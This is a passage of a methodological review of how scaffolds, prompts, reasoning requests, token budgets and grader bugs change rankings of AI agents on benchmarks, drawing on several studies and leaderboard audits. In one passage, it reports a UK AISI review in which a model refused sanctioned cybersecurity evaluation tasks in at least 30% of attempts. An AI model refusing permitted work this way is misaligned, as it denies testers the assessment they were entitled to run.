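In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code that the agent had to repair so that it looked different but behaved the same, for example by renaming variables or adding lines that never run. They did not change the prompt or the examples, but they ran many more attempts per task. Four models attempted 54 tasks from two versions of SWE-bench in two scaffolds, with 20 runs on the original code and 20 on rewritten versions.

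Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, by up to 6.7 points. The ranking of models by success rate stayed the same in three of the four pairings of scaffold and benchmark. In the fourth, the only swap was between two models that had started 0.2 points apart. One would expect this when a change lowers every score by a few points and the models are further apart than that.

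The ranking by robustness (how little each model lost) depended on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in the simpler scaffold and 5.5 in the other, while MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 and 0.5 respectively. These losses are small, and the interval around the loss excluded zero in only 6 of the 16 combinations, so the exact order is uncertain. The sample also favours Claude Opus 4.5, because Mahmud and colleagues chose only tasks that Opus had already solved.

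### Changing only the prompt on static questions

The cleanest evidence about prompts comes from questions that a model answers in one go. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven benchmarks of general and medical questions with five prompts:

- The standard prompt from HELM, a public leaderboard, with no examples and no request for reasoning.
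- The same instruction in a template from DSPy, a tool for building prompts.
- The DSPy template with a request to reason step by step, which added only 26 tokens.
- Two automatically optimised prompts (BFRS and MIPROv2), which also ask for reasoning and can include up to three worked examples. MIPROv2 can rewrite the instruction too.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks. The 95% intervals are about ±3.3 points.

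| Model | Standard | Template | Template with reasoning | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 65.1% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 59.7% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 60.4% |

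Most of the improvement came from asking the models to reason. Averaged over the six models, accuracy was 60.5% with the standard prompt, 61.4% with the template and 66.2% with reasoning added. The optimised prompts reached only 66.3%, although they added more than ten times as many tokens.

The gains were unequal, but the six models ranked in the same order in every column. Adding the request to reason raised the scores of the five models without built-in reasoning by 4 to 10 points and lowered the score of o3-mini, the only reasoning model, by half a point. This narrowed o3-mini's lead over Claude from 8.1 points to 3.3. A reasoning prompt seems most likely to change a ranking when one model already reasons and the other doesn't. Such pairs are less common now that many models have built-in reasoning.

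Aali and colleagues report that rankings shifted on five of the seven benchmarks when they scored each model with its best-performing prompt instead of the standard one. The models in the second ranking may therefore have different prompts. Taking the best of several scores on the test questions also favors prompts that did well by chance.

Comparing the template with and without reasoning is a fairer test because every model gets the same change. The published tables contain 105 comparisons, each between two models on one benchmark, and 12 of them reversed when the prompt included a request to reason. None of the 12 had leads larger than two standard errors both with and without the request. The reversal that came closest was on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, where o3-mini led Claude by 2.2 points without the request and trailed by 2.2 points with it. Each lead is about 1.6 or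 1.7 standard errors if the two models' results are independent. Since both models answered the same questions, the true standard errors are probably smaller, so this reversal could be real.

Aali and colleagues also varied reasoning on MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations, while keeping the instructions and examples the same. Reasoning raised Qwen3 4B's average score over three prompts from 8.7% to 21.7% and GPT-4o's from 19.9% to 26.8%. Qwen3 4B gained almost twice as many points as GPT-4o but still scored lower.

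### Which reversals exceed the noise

The table applies the two-sided test to the most notable swaps in these studies. The numbers in brackets are the leads in standard errors, calculated from the task counts or published intervals as if the two models' results were independent.

| Test | Models | Lead under one condition | Lead under another |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench retail | GPT-4o and Haiku 4.5 | Act: GPT-4o by 6.7 points (0.4) | ReAct: Haiku by 6.7 (0.4) |
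| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | ReAct: GPT-5.5 by 7.0 (1.2) | Planner-then-executor: Gemini by 3.8 (0.8) |
| GAIA Level 2, failed runs left out | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | ReAct: GPT-5.5 by 20.6 (3.6) | Planner-actor-rater: Opus by 5.8 (1.1) |
| MedCalc-Bench | o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Template: o3-mini by 12.8 (6.4) | With reasoning: Claude by 1.1 (0.5) |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 4B | Standard: Gemini by 3.8 (2.2) | Template with reasoning: Qwen by 5.6 (3.5) |
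| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B | Standard: Llama by 19.8 (9.0) | MIPROv2: Qwen by 12.1 (5.6) |

Only the last two reversals pass on both sides, and neither came from asking for reasoning. On GSM8K, the DSPy template alone put Qwen 6.8 points ahead of Gemini, reversing their order before the request to reason was added. This result also deserves some caution because it is one of many possible comparisons and Gemini's lead only just passes.

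The reversal on MMLU-Pro is far too large to be chance, but it mostly shows that the optimiser, MIPROv2, failed with one model, Llama. Llama scored 56.5% with the optimised prompt, lower than with the standard prompt (64.7%) or the template with reasoning (68.5%). The optimiser had only 70 questions, fewer than its intended minimum of about 200. With the plain request to reason, Llama was still 2.3 points ahead of Qwen.

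On MedCalc-Bench, o3-mini did much better than Claude at medical calculations when the prompt used only the template, but there was no clear difference between them when the prompt also included a request to reason. The request changed the conclusion substantially, although the results don't establish that it reversed the ranking.

No reversal between agents has a statistically clear lead both before and after the switch. The strongest candidate is the reversal between GPT-5.5 and Opus on GAIA. If the failed runs are left out, Opus clearly closed a 20-point gap, but its lead afterwards could be chance. If they are included, Opus would have beaten GPT-5.5 with planner-actor-rater only if 22 of its 43 runs that hit the fault had succeeded. That is plausible, since Opus succeeded in about 85% of the runs that finished. Even if its true lead were 5.8 points, a test would need about 290 questions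 of similar difficulty for that lead to reach two standard errors, and Starace had 86. The two scaffolds also had different tools, so a larger test would have to give both the same tools before a reversal could be attributed to the prompts or the planning.

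## Statistical studies and audits of public leaderboards

Most controlled comparisons of agents were too small to show whether two models had really swapped ranks. Public leaderboards have far more data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has almost 30,000 task attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. But nobody planned these attempts as an experiment. Twelve of the models ran in only one scaffold, while others ran in nine or more, and the scaffolds differ in many ways at once. Statistical analysis can estimate how much the models' ranking depends on the scaffold, but it can't identify which part of the scaffold is responsible.

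### Splitting up the variation in scores

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed these attempts with generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing. It estimates how much of a score reflects the person tested and how much reflects the particular questions and examiners. Here the models take the place of the people, the tasks are the questions and the scaffolds are the examiners. For each benchmark, the researchers model the probability $p$ that an attempt succeeds as

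$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta + u_T + u_M + u_S + u_{TM} + u_{TS} + u_{MS}$$

The first three $u$ terms are the easiness of the task, the general strength of the model and the general strength of the scaffold. The last three are for combinations of these. For example, $u_{MS}$ is positive if a model does better in a scaffold than their separate strengths would predict. Each term has its own variance, such as $\sigma_M^2$ for models. Chance and anything else specific to one attempt go into a residual variance $\sigma_e^2$, which this kind of statistical model fixes at $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29.

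A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their order, so $u_S$ adds no noise to a ranking of models. If each model attempts $n_T$ tasks in each of $n_S$ scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{TM}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T\, n_S}}$$

This is the squared correlation between the models' measured results and the results they would average over all tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. More tasks shrink two of the three noise terms but leave the model–scaffold term as it was. With unlimited tasks, the reliability therefore stops at

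$$\lim_{n_T \to \infty} R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MS}^2/n_S}$$

To see how this works, take the invented values $\sigma_M^2 = 1$, $\sigma_{TM}^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_{MS}^2 = 0.5$.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.86 |

The second and fourth rows both use 100 attempts per model. Adding a second scaffold raises the reliability by 0.14, while adding 50 more tasks raises it by less than 0.02.

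A company that will deploy a particular combination of model and scaffold, which Hardy and colleagues call a system, needs a different calculation. The strength of the scaffold and its fit with the model are now part of what the company wants to measure. If $\sigma_S^2 = 0.5$ and $\sigma_{TS}^2 = 1$ in the same example, then 50 tasks rank the systems with a reliability of

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{MS}^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{MS}^2 + (\sigma_{TM}^2 + \sigma_{TS}^2 + \sigma_e^2)/n_T} = \frac{2}{2 + 5.29/50} \approx 0.95$$

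The same 50 tasks can thus be excellent for choosing a system and mediocre for ranking the models inside the systems.

### Reliable rankings of systems, less reliable rankings of models

The real data show the same pattern. The table gives the median estimates from Hardy and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
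| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| TAU-bench airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, but only two rank models with a reliability above 0.75. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097, with the largest gain on TAU-bench. Online Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and adding more would hardly improve its ranking of models.

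Hardy and colleagues also measure agreement between scaffolds, meaning how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks:

$$A = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{TM}^2/n_T}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{TM}^2/n_T + \sigma_{MS}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_T}$$

The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Their 95% intervals are wide, 0.004 to 0.577 and 0.631 to 0.947 respectively, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. Since the two intervals don't overlap, the benchmarks probably differ. The estimates in between are harder to trust. On USACO, 13 models produced 14 combinations with two scaffolds, so only one model ran in both. In the SWE-bench sample, only two models did. One or two models are too few to show whether scaffolds preserve a ranking, so those estimates rely heavily on the statistical assumptions.

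The reliabilities for models also seem to apply to rankings made with a single scaffold, although the paper presents them as reflecting the leaderboard's actual coverage. When $n_S = 1$, the formulas for $R$ and $A$ have the same denominator and give nearly equal results, as the published values are on almost every benchmark. If so, the formula implies that averaging each model's results over two scaffolds would raise the limit for GAIA from 0.33 to about 0.49, and the limit for Online Mind2Web from 0.15 to about 0.27.

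Pooling benchmarks makes rankings of models on agent tasks in general more reliable. For the same number of tasks, the projected reliability rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine, because a model's advantage on one benchmark partly offsets its weakness on another. Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

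In a simpler version of the analysis, differences in task difficulty account for about 33% of all the variance in results, differences between models for about 3.3%, and the fit between model and scaffold for about 2.2%. More than half of that 2.2% is specific to one benchmark. The last two shares are small, but a ranking depends on their relative size, and the noise from the scaffold is about two thirds as large as the signal from the model.

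### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that rankings stay stable when the scaffold changes, even though absolute scores don't. The study, which aimed to save money by running fewer tasks, covers seven of the same nine benchmarks plus Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with published results for 101 agents in 23 scaffolds. To test rankings under a new scaffold, Ndzomga set aside all the agents that used one scaffold, chose a subset of tasks based on the other agents' results, and checked whether the subset ranked the set-aside agents in the same order as the full benchmark.

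With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the average rank correlation was 0.92, and about 90% of pairs of agents were ranked correctly. Predictions of the agents' scores were much worse, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.65. Averaged over all the methods, the rank correlation was 0.87 and the $R^2$ was 0.50. The simple rule of keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved worked well, and it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks.

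Rankings count as "stable" here if a subset of tasks reproduces them, even when they change between scaffolds. If model A beats model B in one scaffold and loses to it in another, a subset that reproduces both results still gets a perfect rank correlation. Ndzomga's rule reached a rank correlation of 0.91 with about a third of the tasks on Online Mind2Web, where Hardy and colleagues found the lowest agreement between scaffolds. Both results can be right because they measure different things. Ndzomga suggests, as a possible explanation, that scaffolds can rarely lift a weak model past a much stronger one, but doesn't test this.

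*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) analyzed the published results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues. Only 61 submissions named a single usable model. Among models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine scaffolds. The top 30 submissions, by comparison, were all within 8.8 points of each other.

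Liu and colleagues then fitted an additive model, in which each score is the sum of a constant, a scaffold effect and a model effect:

$$y = \mu + \alpha_{\text{scaffold}} + \beta_{\text{model}}$$

The additive fit was almost perfect, with an $R^2$ of 0.989. If scores really were additive, changing the scaffold could never reorder the models. But the fit used 16 parameters to match only 20 scores, each from a different combination of 10 scaffolds and 7 models. The same fit to pure noise would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.79 on average. The standard correction for the number of parameters lowers 0.989 to about 0.95. Additivity is therefore a decent description of the broad pattern, but with only four more scores than parameters, the fit is weak evidence against exceptions.

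The researchers found exceptions when they tested for them directly. In six of nine cases, the gap between two scaffolds differed significantly from one model to another. In two of those six, the order of the scaffolds reversed, with the gap changing by 15 and 17 points. The reversals affect which scaffold is better for a given model, but the models themselves may have stayed in the same order. The tests account for chance in the selection of tasks but not for differences between repeated runs. All three cases the paper details involve the scaffold epam-ai-run, whose three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 issues. When the researchers used each combination's best submission instead of its average, there were still five significant cases.

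The spread of the models explains much of the remaining difference between the studies. In the additive fit, the model effects ranged over 48 points, far more than scaffolds usually change a gap between models. On a leaderboard of similar models, the gaps are much closer in size to those changes. In the invented example, raising $\sigma_M^2$ from 1 to 4, which doubles the typical distance between models, increases the limit with one scaffold from 0.67 to 0.89 without any change in the scaffolds.

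In a real example of how much the spread matters, Liu and colleagues calculated KR-20, a measure of how consistently a set of tasks separates the systems tested. It was 0.994 over all 134 submissions but 0.475 over the top ten. All of the top ten solved the same 285 issues and failed the same 51, so their results differed only on the remaining 164. No two neighbouring entries in the top 30 differed significantly. A benchmark can therefore rank a broad field of models well but fail to rank the few that a buyer is choosing between.

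### Episodes that nobody graded

All of these analyses assume the published scores are correct. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026), a separate audit by a researcher outside the SWE-bench team, checked some of those scores against the logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The largest error affected the TAU-bench airline tasks.

TAU-bench grades an attempt only if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The leaderboard's Generalist scaffold often sent a closing message and exited, and the simulated customer usually didn't reply with the signal. In those cases, the grader never ran, and the leaderboard recorded the attempt as a failure. The grader ran on only 51% of the Generalist's attempts, compared with 98% for Tool-Calling, the scaffold written for TAU-bench.

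Liu graded the rest by replaying the agents' recorded actions and applying the benchmark's own rule. The audit covered the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the booking database. With the new grades, the Generalist's accuracy on these tasks rose from 30% to 43%. Among the nine models that had run in both scaffolds, Tool-Calling had led by 13 points, but the new grades left the two scaffolds tied.

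Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. An agent passes those in TAU-bench whenever the database is unchanged at the end, so it can pass some of them without doing much. But the same rule had always applied to Tool-Calling, so the corrected comparison is fairer than the original. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's accuracy still rose from 28% to 33%, and each of the 23 newly passed attempts contained the required change. Regrading doesn't fix the tasks themselves, and Princeton lists almost half of them as flawed.

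The missing grades also distorted the ranking of models. Liu reports the accuracy of nine models in both scaffolds. Comparing these figures shows that which of two models scored higher depended on the scaffold for 9 of the 36 pairs in the published scores, and for 5 after regrading. Some of the differences in accuracy are only a point or two, but the grader clearly caused part of what looked like the scaffold's effect on the ranking.

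Hardy and colleagues almost certainly used the uncorrected scores. They list the Generalist among their TAU-bench scaffolds and mention no regrading, and the leaderboard's archived scores were still unchanged in November 2026. They also list the few-shot scaffold, whose results the leaderboard had withdrawn in December 2025 because of leaked test tasks, according to its *TAU-bench Airline* page. Two of the three scaffolds behind the TAU-bench estimates therefore had faulty scores, and the true agreement between scaffolds is probably higher than the study's average estimate of 0.55.

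The study's overall conclusion is safer, because the results were generally stable when Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis with each benchmark left out in turn. The exception was CORE-Bench Hard, whose removal lowered the estimated reliability most. The audit found no missing grades on the other eight benchmarks, but it didn't check most of those benchmarks for them.

A result about reasoning effort is more doubtful. The leaderboard's airline scores that fell at higher effort came from the Generalist scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 fell the most, by 11 tasks. Regrading turned about 11 failures into passes across two Opus 4.1 runs, presumably the same two that showed this drop. If most of those passes were in the high-effort run, the drop would nearly disappear. The audit doesn't separate the runs by effort, so it is now unclear whether more reasoning hurt any of the three models on these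 tasks.

The audit found other errors that would be hard to notice from the scores:

- The leaderboard counted some model calls twice when it added up costs. This exactly doubled the reported token use, and with it the cost, in 70 of 134 runs and left 46 correct. Kapoor and colleagues had designed the leaderboard to plot accuracy against cost, so the error moves some systems on that plot and not others. Comparisons within one model and scaffold are less affected, since the doubling depended mainly on the scaffold and the model's provider.
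- In 68% of 2,334 airline records, the list of the agent's actions also contained actions that the grader had performed while checking the answer. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools at all, but the record contained a complete correct solution.
- On τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench, a corrected grader moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth on the banking tasks. A bug in the regrading command lowered four other scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error.

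The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the three problems on their site within five weeks and added notes to its pages. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers shouldn't compare directly with Tool-Calling's.

### Equal scores from different tasks

Two scaffolds can have the same score but solve different tasks, even when the grading is correct. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran three recent models on CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected set of 39 tasks in which the agent has to reproduce results from published papers. They ran each model in two general scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, and in its own developer's scaffold (Claude Code or Codex CLI). The brackets give the setting for built-in reasoning.

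| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% (off) | 82.1% (on) | 89.7% (on) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (off) | 82.1% (off) | 92.3% (adaptive) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% (medium) | 84.6% (high) | 94.9% (medium) |

Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 32 with OpenCode, but each run solved six tasks that the other failed. With the best of the three scaffolds for each task, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each have solved all 39. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. Across the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues similarly found an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model.

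The 12 disagreements are weaker evidence than they seem, because each combination ran only once. If every task had the same 82% chance of success, two independent runs in the same scaffold would disagree on about 11 of the 39 tasks. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the number expected from chance is lower, but nobody has measured it for this model. Liu cites earlier work on coding agents in which switching scaffolds changed the outcome of no more tasks than rerunning the same scaffold did. Reasoning was also turned on in OpenCode and off in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold wasn't the only difference.

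The logs are better evidence that the scaffold changed how the models worked. GPT-5.4 got its answer by looking at an image of a figure in 1% of its Codex CLI runs and 56% of its CORE-Agent runs. Opus 4.5 did so in 3% of its Claude Code runs and 62% of its CORE-Agent runs. Looking at a figure worked 93% of the time if the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time if the agent had abandoned the code and fallen back on the figure. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to such fallbacks.

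The models' ranking also differed between scaffolds. GPT-5.4 was 19 tasks behind Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent and one task ahead in OpenCode, at a higher reasoning setting. The first gap is far too large to be chance, but a one-task lead is no evidence that GPT-5.4 is better in OpenCode. The results do show that a scaffold can greatly change the apparent gap between two strong models.

### Why these studies can't isolate the prompt

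These studies all vary whole scaffolds. For instance, Tool-Calling and the Generalist have different step limits, and Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the prompt, while the Generalist has to open a file to read it. Hardy and colleagues state that their data don't support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another, so readers can't attribute the large model–scaffold effects to reasoning prompts or demonstrations.

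The study counts built-in reasoning as part of the model. It treats GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two different models, so any effect of effort counts as a difference between models. A tester who counted effort as part of the setup would divide the variance differently and could get a different reliability from the same attempts.

The withdrawn few-shot results are the closest thing on the leaderboard to a test of demonstrations. In Liu's audit, the nine models averaged 42% with the few-shot scaffold and 39% with Tool-Calling. GPT-4.1 scored 51% with few-shot and 29% with Tool-Calling, while DeepSeek V3 scored 22% and 38%. Such uneven differences could easily change the models' ranking, but some are probably due to chance, since each model had only one or two runs. The leaked tasks also make it impossible to tell whether GPT-4.1 learned from the examples or copied the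 answers.

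## How testers choose and report prompts

A tester planning a new comparison can avoid the mixture of scaffolds found on public leaderboards by running every model with the same prompt or by looking for the best prompt for each model. Both designs are defensible, but they measure different things and can produce different winners. In the earlier invented example, model A beat model B with a short prompt but lost with a reasoning prompt. A tester who gave both models the short prompt would choose A, while one who gave each model its best prompt would choose B.

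### One shared prompt or the best prompt for each model

In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu and colleagues imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold, the difference is evidence about the models, though only under that scaffold. If each ran in a scaffold tuned for it, the scores compare two complete systems, and the higher score may be due to better engineering. Zhu and colleagues therefore want testers to declare a "candidate boundary", which separates what is competing from what belongs to the test. Prompts inside the boundary count as part of the competitor, and every competitor must use the same prompts outside it.

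| | Same prompt for every model | Best prompt found for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which model does better under this condition? | What can each model reach? |
| Typical use | Replacing the model in an existing product | Choosing a whole system, or judging how dangerous a model could be |
| Main weakness | The prompt may suit one developer's models | The result depends on tuning effort and luck |

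If testers give every model the same prompt, a model can't win just because it had a better prompt than the others. Using one prompt also takes less work, and other testers can repeat it. But the same prompt may suit some models better than others. On ALFWorld, the format instruction that Claude 3 Opus needed sharply lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score, so a tester who used one prompt for both models would largely have decided the winner by choosing whether to include that instruction.

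The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts in October 2025. Nine models from two developers had each attempted 71 cybersecurity puzzles ten times in the same ReAct scaffold. One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts, usually by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers. Three others from the same developer called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for a call in every message. Two models from the other developer hardly used their built-in reasoning, even though AISI had set it to high. AISI didn't test other prompts, so it is unknown how much a different prompt would have raised the scores, but a run in which the model refused is poor evidence of what it can do.

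Tuning the prompt for each model can fix such problems. It is also closer to what safety testers need to know, since a person trying to misuse a model would try more than one prompt. But testers rarely put the same work into every model. For example, according to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon research and did lighter work on the rest. That research estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR treats the results as reasonable lower bounds, but that isn't enough to compare models, because one model's score may be much further below the best it could achieve than another's.

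METR's confidence intervals don't cover uncertainty from the choice of prompt or the amount of tuning. In a March analysis, METR (2026) says it calculates them by resampling families of related tasks, then the tasks, then the attempts, separately for each model, so they reflect chance in the tasks and the runs. A January update offers some reassurance. In it, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models with new tasks and new testing software, and the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. METR left out some older models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because they would have needed significant changes to how the scaffold calls tools, so even a standard scaffold may not work for every generation of models.

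Some researchers object that a standard scaffold denies credit to people who build better ones. Zhu and colleagues answer that leaderboards can keep separate tracks for models and for complete systems. Another objection is that testers should run models in the products people use, such as a developer's own coding agent. Zhu and colleagues agree when the product itself is being evaluated. But if its developer built it around one model, testing another model in it may mostly measure how well that model and the product fit together.

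A tester can also run every model with the same small set of prompts and publish all the scores. Each prompt then compares the models under the same condition, and each model's best score roughly shows what it can reach with equal prompting effort. The set can still favour one developer's models, but readers can check whether the top-scoring model changes from prompt to prompt.

### METR's three classes of failure

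METR published guidelines in March 2024 for finding the most a model can do with moderate tuning. They belong to a collection that METR labelled version 0.1 and hoped to improve, but no later version of the guidelines seems to have appeared. METR based them on its experience testing models and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

The tester begins with a scaffold that at least lets the model reason in writing, use a command line and handle long tasks. The tester then runs the model with this scaffold on development tasks, reads the failed runs and sorts the failures into three classes.

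| Class | Example | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: unrelated to ability, with a fix that would work on almost any task | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fixes it wherever it appears, even in the final test, or counts the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the development tasks, but lets failures in the final test stand |
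| Tradeoff: easy to fix here, but the fix may do harm elsewhere | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treats it as spurious, or works on it with the development tasks and lets the remaining failures stand |

The tradeoff example describes a common risk of reasoning prompts. An instruction to check each step may help on short tasks but use up the budget on long ones, so no single wording is right for both.

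Testers fix the spurious failures and deal with all the other major types of failure before running the final test. If new types keep appearing, they deal with only the five most important. Afterwards, they declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically. METR suggests that another team then try to raise it, which would show how much the first team had missed.

The weak point is the tester's judgement. METR wants testers to read every run that scored below the maximum, and they may count some of those failures as successes. Lucky successes get less attention, although METR lists warning signs for them, such as success on very hard tasks. When the purpose is to warn of dangerous abilities, a score that is slightly too high is safer than one that is too low. In a ranking of models, it would matter whether the tester had been equally generous to all of them.

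### AISI's checklist and token budgets

The AI Security Institute introduced a checklist for its researchers in July 2025. It covers setting a baseline, running a pilot study, avoiding data leaks and fixing egregious failures. Researchers are also expected to try every prompting technique that might help, including chain-of-thought reasoning, and to report what failed as well as what worked. Reporting failures matters because readers will interpret the best score differently if they know the team tried 20 prompts.

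AISI has since paid more attention to how many tokens an agent may use. In March 2026, it explained that limits on turns, tokens, time or spending keep tests affordable and comparable. Until recently, these limits also did little harm, because many models stopped making progress early. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), that is no longer true of cybersecurity tasks. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours. The higher limit also made the trend among models from the past year about 60% steeper.

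The effect is much smaller on some other benchmarks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models in one ReAct-style scaffold with far larger budgets than usual. The table gives the average gain from exceeding the usual budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
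| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

On the two software benchmarks, the usual upper limits were high enough to capture nearly all the gain. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The scoring rule was also generous, since the agent could submit up to 999 answers per run and needed only one correct answer on most of the benchmarks. Allowing repeated submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 points. In runs where the model wasn't told whether its answers were right, counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. That lower rate is closer to what a user without an answer key would get.

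McFadyen and colleagues kept the prompts and token budgets the same for all six models, but used the "xhigh" effort setting for the Anthropic models and "high" for the OpenAI models.

A token limit can also change which prompt looks best. On AppWorld, each extra example trajectory added about 100,000 tokens per task, or a tenth of a one-million-token budget. If an agent with examples fails because it ran out of tokens, the examples may still have been useful. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which extra tokens would not let them solve harder tasks.

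### Choosing a prompt by its score

A tester who reports the best of several scores will usually overstate the result, as in the earlier example with ten prompts. With four equally good prompts, 50 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of each score is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 7.1 \text{ points}$$

Some of the four scores will be above 50% and some below, purely by chance. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the four is on average 1.03 standard errors too high:

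$$1.03 \times 7.1 \approx 7.3 \text{ points}$$

The tester would therefore report about 57% on average, even though no prompt is better than the others. The bias grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of tasks.

| Equally good prompts tried | Average bias with 50 tasks | Average bias with 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
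| 10 | 10.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 13.2 points | 4.2 points |

In practice the bias is often smaller, because the prompts are tested on the same tasks. If the 50 tasks are easy, all four scores rise together, which doesn't make any one prompt look better than the others. If the errors in the scores have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 7.3 to 5.1 points.

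This bias produces a false ranking when testers try more prompts for one model than for another. If two models are equally good but the tester tries four prompts for the first and only one for the second, the first will seem about 7 points better on average. Trying four prompts for each removes most of this advantage, but both scores will still be too high.

Held-out tasks, which the tester doesn't use when choosing the prompt, remove the bias. Let $S_i$ be the true success rate with prompt $i$, and let $e_i$ be the error in its score on the development tasks. The tester chooses the prompt $i^*$ with the highest value of $S_i + e_i$, which favours prompts with a lucky error. On new tasks the chosen prompt has a new error, $e'_{i^*}$, that played no part in the choice. Its average is zero, so

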